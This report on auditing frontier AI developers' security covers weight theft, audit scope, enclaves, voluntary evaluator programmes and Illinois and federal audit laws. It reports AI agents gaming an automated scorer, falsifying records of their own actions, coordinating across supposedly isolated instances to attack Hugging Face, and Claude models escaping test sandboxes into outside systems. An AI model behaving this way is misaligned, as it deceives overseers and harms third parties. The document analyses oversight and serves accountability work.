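A developer has many models, and the best-known one may also be the best guarded. Suppose the auditor examines only the storage for the public model and finds its security excellent, but the developer has also sent a customised copy of the weights to a large customer's data centre, where the customer's staff run the machines. A thief would be more likely to target that copy, which the auditor did not examine.

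In the Hugging Face incident, the risky system was something other than the public product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Auditors can reduce the risk of missing such a system by asking for access to the company's most capable internal systems. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

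Settings also change after the auditor leaves. Suppose an auditor confirms in March that hardware limits the connection out of the weight store to one megabyte a second, so a thief would need 23 days to copy two terabytes. In April, engineers raise the limit to 100 megabytes a second to move data to a new site and forget to lower it. The same theft would now take less than six hours, even though the audit report was accurate in March. An audit can also be wrong about the real system if the auditor tests a rehearsal copy with different settings.

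A system can be insecure even when each of its parts is secure. Suppose a developer runs two AI agents. One can read the code repository but has no internet access, while the other can use the internet but cannot read the repository. Both can use the same internal message board, so if the first agent posts a password there, the second can send it outside. An auditor who checked each agent's permissions separately would approve both. Checking parts separately can also overstate risk, since a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

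Testing the whole assembly makes the results harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explains that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research adds that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the settings in which evaluators tested the model. An auditor therefore needs to test the separate parts, which gives results that are easier to interpret, and also try to break the whole, which may reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

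The remaining error is to mistake the security of the product for the security of the company's secrets. Hired hackers might spend a month attacking the customer interface and get nowhere, while every contractor can log in to an old research server that holds a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues note thefts of AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies and suspect that there are many cases the public does not know about.

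To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to consider the whole company, including its models and software, its computing hardware, and how its people make decisions. Smaller audits would still be useful if each report stated what a reader must assume before applying the finding more widely. For example, a report on the public model's storage might state that it did not cover copies held by customers, so the hospital would know to ask about them.

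### Deeper access and the risk of leaks

An auditor who sees the whole company becomes a security risk to it. One with several clients could leak the secrets of them all.

Brundage and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, a term from arms control. One person with knowledge of developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that trade secrets and evidence about risk overlap, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

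#### Working on site

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to keep the evidence in the developer's building. METR and Redwood worked this way at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, each with one researcher under escort. This prevents the easiest leaks, such as those from a lost laptop or a hacked email account, although an auditor could still disclose what they remember.

Escorts can also weaken the audit. An employee who watches the auditor choose which alarm to test may warn colleagues. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests. Supervision does little harm while an auditor reads contracts, but it could spoil a surprise test of the security team, so the company would have to tell only one or two people outside the team beforehand.

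#### Vetting people and dividing the secrets

A developer can insist on background checks and give each auditor only part of the information. Companies already do something similar in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions that the information could distort. In AI audits, export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

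Dividing the information limits what any one person can leak, but it also makes it harder to notice when parts that are secure separately become insecure together, as with the agents and the message board. Somebody has to see all the pieces, which would give a foreign intelligence service good reason to recruit that person.

#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The developer loads its model into the enclave, and the auditor loads a private set of tests. Both sides approve the program that will run, and only the results they agreed to release leave the enclave. The auditor never holds the model's weights, and the developer can't train the model to pass the tests because it never sees them.

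Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia's H100 chips with PySyft, a software framework from OpenMined. As of January 2026, such pilots had used only small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. The method would need to become much more efficient before it could handle a frontier model.

Even at full scale, an enclave would mainly help auditors answer questions about how a model behaves. They could not use it to find out whether the company has left a backup of the weights on another server. The enclave's security also depends on its chip, which may not withstand physical tampering.

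#### Cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to that data without disclosing it. Later, the developer could prove that the model now answering customers matches the commitment. If somebody had swapped the model, the developer could not produce a valid proof. Anyone can check the proof without having access to the model or trusting an auditor.

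Researchers are developing such proofs for properties like privacy and fairness, but Brundage and colleagues say that the calculations are still too demanding to use at scale. Even with faster computers, the proofs would cover only the data to which the developer has committed. A proof can establish that nobody has altered a log since the developer committed to it, but not that the log was accurate to begin with. An unchanged fingerprint also can't rule out theft of the weights, because copying a file doesn't change its fingerprint.

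Of these options, only vetted people working on site can currently cover the full range of security evidence, from supplier contracts to faulty door locks. Developers can reduce the danger by giving auditors less access than "deep access" might suggest. An auditor can check who is able to read the weights by using the list of permissions and a way to test it, without reading the weights. Brundage and colleagues include white-box access at AAL-3 partly so that auditors can study how models work inside. A team that examined only security could do much of its work without that access.

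### When a finding expires

Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a developer changes something important to the security of its weights. Then the chance that an audit finding still describes the company is about 53% after six months and 28% after a year. The true rate is unknown, but it is probably not low at companies that release models and build data centres this quickly.

The system audited in the OpenAI pilot was changing before the pilot had finished. According to a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*, METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. The public did not hear the results until 22 October.

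Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of reviews to the speed of change:

- Governance, incident response and general security practices change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year.
- A training run, a model release or a serious incident would prompt its own review.
- Settings and the behaviour of customer interfaces can change within hours, so software would watch them continuously and alert the auditor.

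They also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when any of them no longer holds. For weight security, a certificate might record that there are four copies of the weights at two sites, that 40 people can read them, and that data can leave at no more than one megabyte a second. A fifth copy, a third site or a higher transfer limit would suspend the finding until an auditor reviewed the change. Giving one more person read access probably would not, if that person had gone through the normal approval process.

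Auditors have not agreed on which changes are big enough to matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding whether an error is material, but frontier AI has no equivalent. If every software update counts, auditors will spend their time on trivial changes and developers will stop reporting changes promptly. But with a high threshold, giving ten more people read access each month might never trigger a review, even if the total quadrupled by the end of the year. A certificate could address this by limiting the total as well as each change.

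Events outside the company can also overturn a finding. A researcher may discover a flaw in the chips that store the encryption keys, or criminals may break into a supplier that knows how the developer names its systems. If the developer's next model is far more capable, its weights will also be worth more to a foreign state, and defences that were adequate for the old model may no longer be enough. A new review should therefore follow a serious breach at a supplier, a newly discovered flaw in equipment the developer depends on, or a large jump in capability, even if the security settings haven't changed.

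Developers should report these changes, but an auditor who relies entirely on those reports is again taking the company's word. One alternative is for an auditor to work permanently inside the company with the same access as an employee, much as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear plants. This arrangement gives the auditor the best view of the company, but it also makes the auditor most valuable for a spy to recruit.

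Automated monitoring creates a different risk, because a permanent connection between the auditor and the developer's systems gives attackers another way in. Brundage and colleagues suggest using data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. A diode could send out a small, agreed signal, such as confirmation that a data centre is still running the audited model, without letting anyone send commands back through it. The developer would still have to ensure the signal carried nothing secret. If the signal stopped, the auditor would no longer know whether the finding held and should suspend it until someone found the cause.

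## What outside scrutiny do developers accept without a legal duty, and what has it found?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research into its offices in the summer of 2026, though it had no legal duty to do so. Much of the outside scrutiny of frontier developers is similarly voluntary. The developer decides whom to admit and what to show them, and it can usually keep some facts out of the published report. Such arrangements became more common that autumn, after models broke into other organisations' systems.

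| Arrangement | Who takes part | Access | Publication | If the developer backs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by British and American government institutes | Developers that choose to, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Models and products, sometimes before release | OpenAI itself announced the security flaws that American testers found in 2025 | The institute goes without |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Government access to models for up to 30 days | Framework kept secret | The order creates no licence to lose |
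| Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report | The forum's member companies | The minimum each assessment needs | No common rule | Nothing to breach, as it describes practices |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR, with more limited roles for others | For METR, close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | METR, subject to redactions | METR can object in public |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | Different for each | Varies, subject to redactions | Apollo can report some refusals |
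| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Unspecified | No duty to publish | No penalty |

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models that developers choose to share with them. Much of this testing examines what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

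One exercise came closer to a security examination. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a CAISI team attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then built an attack that worked about half the time. The exercise covered only this product and did not examine how OpenAI stores its model weights.

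A developer can also withhold its next model from testers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision caused concern at the institute and elsewhere in the British government. The institute's earlier work with Anthropic gave it no right to test the new model.

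The American government planned a wider scheme in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a framework for access to new models. Under this framework, developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A draft from May had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the delay in signing to industry objections. According to MeriTalk, the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer that does not take part can still release its model.

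*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that White House officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. These meetings show that the companies had discussed the framework, but not that any of them had submitted a model. Goryachev also reports that the threshold for falling within the framework is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new model meets it or whether the developer ignored the framework.

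Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants government reviews to be mandatory, argues that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government testers. An NSA analyst who knows how foreign services steal secrets would be a good judge of a developer's defences, but would not see them by spending 30 days with a model.

### What developers say outsiders are for

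In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives its members' view that outsiders can confirm a developer's own safety work, test a model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

An assessor might confirm a result by rerunning a test or checking whether it measures the right thing. A biology test, for instance, may measure textbook knowledge when the developer needs to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon. An assessor can also review the whole argument, from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe. The forum admits that this kind of review shows how the safeguards are supposed to work but may reveal little about how they perform under stress.

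Assessors who use their own methods can find risks that the developer never thought to test for. They may also attack the safeguards directly, as a criminal would. Other outsiders only lend expertise to the developer's own assessment, as when a biologist helps write a test. Their help improves the test but is not an audit, and the forum says this kind of work is less about evaluating safety claims.

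The report covers assessments of models and their safeguards, but not broader auditing or checks on regulatory compliance. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, while protecting training data and model weights. That rule works well for testing a chatbot's answers, but checking whether an engineer could steal the weights requires far more information, and a developer could easily use "minimum" as a reason to refuse to provide it.

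The forum describes practices that its members use or have considered, and says that no prescribed standards exist. It also says that rules for sharing findings still need to be worked out, so a member can leave all of an assessor's findings unpublished without breaking a promise to the forum.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and promised, as a first step, to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea and said evaluators at his company would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

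#### Anthropic

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company that was already its business partner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

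Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. To limit leaks, the team works separately from METR's other researchers, including those on other projects with Anthropic.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, work on narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier.

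The choice of which team's access to match would limit a security audit more than the excluded categories, which would not seriously hamper it. Someone with a risk researcher's access may see the results of every safety test but be unable to inspect building passes, laptops or the machines that store encryption keys. A security evaluator would need access comparable to the security staff's.

#### OpenAI

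OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, which it announced on 16 November, are narrower. METR's alignment assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and cannot share results about internal-only models with the public, thezvi reports. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like the outside expertise that the Frontier Model Forum describes than like a check on the company.

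Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

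Assessors also have limited access to OpenAI's staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

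These restrictions matter more for security than for testing a model. An engineer may know that her team shares a password, or that a colleague disabled an alarm because it kept going off. She is unlikely to tell an auditor if a manager has to hear about the conversation first. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other staff may now hesitate to speak to an assessor.

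Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) judged, as thezvi did, that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. thezvi also points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The visible consequence has been criticism, and a customer who had relied on Altman's words in September would have had little other recourse.

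### The White House Accord

Between the two chief executives' promises and OpenAI's agreements came a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September. It sets out four layers of oversight, which the National Law Review describes:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
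- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

Financial companies have long used much the same structure, which gives bad news a route past the managers responsible.

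The document does not say who qualifies as independent, what the auditor must examine or how, or what the committee must do about a serious finding. It does not require anyone to publish a report. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no agency supervises it. It says that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

The Accord also does not clearly cover the theft of model weights. It lists cybersecurity among the dangers to watch for in models, alongside biological and chemical threats and the possibility that a model gets into systems in unintended ways. A company could hire an auditor to check how well it monitors all of these dangers without ever asking whether a spy could steal the weights. The Accord covers the containment of the company's own agents much more clearly than it covers theft.

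OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, and Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access. So two of the six signatories had visibly begun outside assessments under these commitments by late November.

### What the completed reviews found

Developers had allowed several outside reviews before they signed any agreement at the White House. METR carried out most of those that are public.

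#### Anthropic's sabotage report

In early 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR (2026) examined whether the evidence supported this. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy of the report and other material. METR published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the date on the report's first version.

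METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting arguments weak. It was concerned that the model might have recognised when it was being tested and behaved better. METR also knew of minor instances of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be others. It was more confident in its conclusion because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Developers do not have that evidence when they are deciding whether to release a model.

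The review shows that outsiders can publicly disagree with a developer. METR went further in May, when its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that another part of Anthropic's risk reporting did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample size, questions and framing made the results weak evidence about risk. A reviewer without access to the internal material might have had to accept Anthropic's summary of the survey.

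#### OpenAI's gpt-oss work

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights. OpenAI ran experiments to judge the models' dangers under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. METR reviewed the methods and made recommendations. METR's *Updates* records that it published a summary in October 2025, including what OpenAI did in response.

This was advice on how to do the experiments. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the tests, so even a thorough review could not establish whether OpenAI's results were correct. It also could not have tested defences against theft, because OpenAI was releasing these weights publicly.

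#### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study how its agents had behaved during the July attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the results on 26 August. The three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total, though OpenAI had initially invited them for only two. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR and Redwood took no payment.

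They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work so that they could trick it. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. All the falsification the researchers saw was small in scale, but it means the systems under investigation had altered part of the evidence.

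The researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The three researchers also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

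OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out in the text. Their report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own.

#### More access, less to read

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn had the opposite result. Three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, METR published its "high-access" *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In it, METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to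 leave out.

Research methods are more valuable to a rival than the details of a past incident. Developers would probably treat security evidence more like Anthropic's research methods, so readers of a security audit would likely have to rely on the auditor much more than readers of the Hugging Face report did.

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could decide which non-public evidence METR might disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. This suggests a workable compromise for security audits, in which the auditor gives the developer the list of weaknesses in private but keeps control of the published verdict.

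### How many examined security?

None of the reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report, OpenAI's gpt-oss work or the Hugging Face incident examined how well the developer protects its weights from theft. The Hugging Face investigation concerned a security breach, but the researchers studied the agents' behaviour and left others to investigate the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

METR published at least 13 reviews, tests and assessments of developers' models or safety work between October 2025 and early November 2026. Judging by their subjects, two of these tested security controls directly. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. In the other, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring, also for three weeks. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, as did CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent.

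Outsiders found at least one flaw in each of the three exercises, though that is a small sample and finding some flaw in a complex system is normal. Nobody has published a comparable attempt on a frontier developer's weight storage, so the absence of reported flaws there is very little evidence that it is secure.

Commercial security companies may have examined more than the public can see. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help determine what the models had done in OpenAI's network and in Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that external advisers, including CrowdStrike, validated key findings and helped to identify improvements. This work was closer to a security examination than METR and Redwood's was, but it covered one incident, and OpenAI reported the results in its own words. A hospital cannot tell from the report which findings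 CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any.

### When the test is the breach

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, like OpenAI's, led to real intrusions. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and had then got into the systems of outside organisations. METR was investigating these intrusions in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

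Outside testers have also had incidents. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI said some incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a testing contractor, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Bringing in an outsider does not make a dangerous test safe, and it can make the test harder to control, because each organisation may assume that the other has checked whether the environment is sealed.

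Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Some of the 80 may have been much less serious than a breach of another company.

OpenAI has since tightened its own testing. According to CyberScoop, the company says it will restrict network access, isolate risky projects, alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and pause work automatically if nobody resolves it. In July, the agents' message board averaged roughly 280 messages and files every half hour, so the agents could still do a lot before anyone responded. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better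 security controls alone will solve the problem.

Auditors who test agents therefore need to ask the same questions about their own tests as about the developer's, including what the agents can reach and who can stop them. They also need to protect the information they take away from an audit. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its digital keys for using public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

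## Which American laws and bills require an audit?

OpenAI and Anthropic can end their arrangements whenever they want. Illinois was the first American state to make audits mandatory, and from 2028 it will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No federal law requires this, although several bills in Congress would.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check | What the checker must decide |
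|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual audit | Whether the developer met the law's requirements and followed its own framework |
| California SB 53 | In force | None required | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | None required | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | House bill, which one sponsor is rewriting | Annual audit, plus a licensed assessor for the largest developers | Whether the developer followed its framework and, for the largest, whether its protections are adequate |
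| American AI Security Act | House bill | Government review before release | Whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or certain weapons |

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later.

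The duty applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The developer and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first qualifies after the duty takes effect has 90 days to comply.

Each of these developers must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

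The definition covers how a developer stores its models, so it includes the danger that a terrorist might steal poorly guarded weights. It does not cover ordinary theft of customer data, so a hospital that uploads patient records to a developer can't assume that the auditor will check how the developer protects them.

#### What the auditor must examine

The framework has to address ten subjects, and three of them bear directly on security:

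- how the developer protects unreleased model weights from modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including models that get around oversight.

The law requires a developer to describe its approach to protecting the weights, but sets no minimum standard for that protection. For example, a developer does not have to reach RAND's SL3 or have two people approve each transfer.

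The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this part of the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain the methods used in the audit. The law does not define substantial compliance, so auditors might apply different standards.

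The law requires auditors to be competent and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but it does not mention experts in security. A firm could therefore meet this requirement with people who know how to test a chatbot for dangerous answers but have never examined a data centre.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The law does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test systems. A developer that wanted a shallow audit could argue that "materials" means only documents, though an auditor could reply that nobody can assess internal controls in detail from documents alone.

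#### One audit year

Suppose a developer had revenue of $2 billion in 2027. On 1 January 2028 it has a framework on its website, in which it promises that two employees will approve every transfer of model weights. In February it hires an auditor. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the developer and the auditor agree on the end of August.

The auditor works at the company's offices and compares the transfer logs with the approval records. Of 300 transfers since January, nine had only one approval, all on a single weekend when engineers were moving weights to a new data centre. The auditor concludes that the company substantially complied, but reports the nine transfers as a material deviation and recommends that software block any transfer without a second approval.

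The company receives the report on 1 September. By 1 October it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It can redact the data centre's location for security reasons, but it must explain the redaction as far as it safely can. It must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

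The attorney general could then sue the company for failing to follow its own framework. Nobody else can sue under the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped the audit would face the same limits, so its first fine could be no more than the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit.

If the developer had promised only "appropriate approval procedures" in its framework, the auditor might have found nothing to report, even though the engineers had moved the weights in the same way. The developer could also weaken its promise halfway through the year if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The audit therefore encourages developers to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

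The duty to report incidents also has a gap. A developer must generally report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but the law's specific category for weight theft covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and quietly kept them, the developer would probably not have to report it.

### California and New York

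California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. An audit requirement is one of the Illinois law's main additions.

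*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore lets developers design their own protections, requires them to disclose their evidence, and empowers government bodies to check their claims. The state can use what it learns to write better rules later.

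How much the state learns depends on choices it has not yet made, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Detail matters especially for security, because officials cannot check whether a developer has kept a vague promise.

Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Without an audit, the state relies heavily on what developers write about themselves.

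California has also passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover standards and registration for AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license them. These measures may produce more auditors, but they do not require frontier developers to hire one.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would require an outside auditor to check whether a developer followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The largest developers would also need a separate outside assessor to judge whether the framework and the company's protections were good enough.

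The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. The higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would also have to publish a framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year.
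- A very large developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to retain a licensed assessor, called an independent verification organization (IVO), which would report at least every six months.

Because its revenue threshold is low, the bill would cover some companies that Illinois excludes. For example, a start-up that had spent $2 billion on training but earned only $100 million would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one.

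#### What counts as an acceptable risk

The IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model is expected to bring society $30 billion in benefits next year, but there is a 1% chance that a foreign government will steal it and use it in attacks that cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk and the developer passes. Now suppose that a new security control would cost $100 million and halve the chance of theft. It would save society an expected $5 billion, fifty times its price, but the developer would pass the test without it.

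The test therefore allows a very useful model to have worse security than a less useful one. It also depends on figures that nobody can estimate well. An auditor can count the people who can read the weights, but would struggle to say whether the annual chance of theft by a state is 1% or 10%, a difference that decides whether the developer in the example passes.

Rules written later could make the test stricter. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including how they cover the security of non-public weights. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for IVOs' assessments. If the rules required hardware limits on outgoing data, for example, a developer would need them even if its model's benefits already outweighed the risk. IVOs would have to rely on their own methods and judgement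 if the rules were vague.

#### Access, reports and penalties

Both kinds of checker would have clearer access rights than in Illinois. The bill would give them access to personnel and systems as well as documents, so they could interview an engineer or test a control. A developer could still impose security rules. An IVO would have to disclose in its report any material limit on its access.

The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not revise it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether the proposed fixes were adequate. By day 30, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could see the full report, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed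 too broad.

If new information showed that an earlier finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to say so. For example, an IVO that learned in April that a copy of the weights was unprotected could not wait until its next report in June. The assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only internally, such as those behind the Hugging Face incident.

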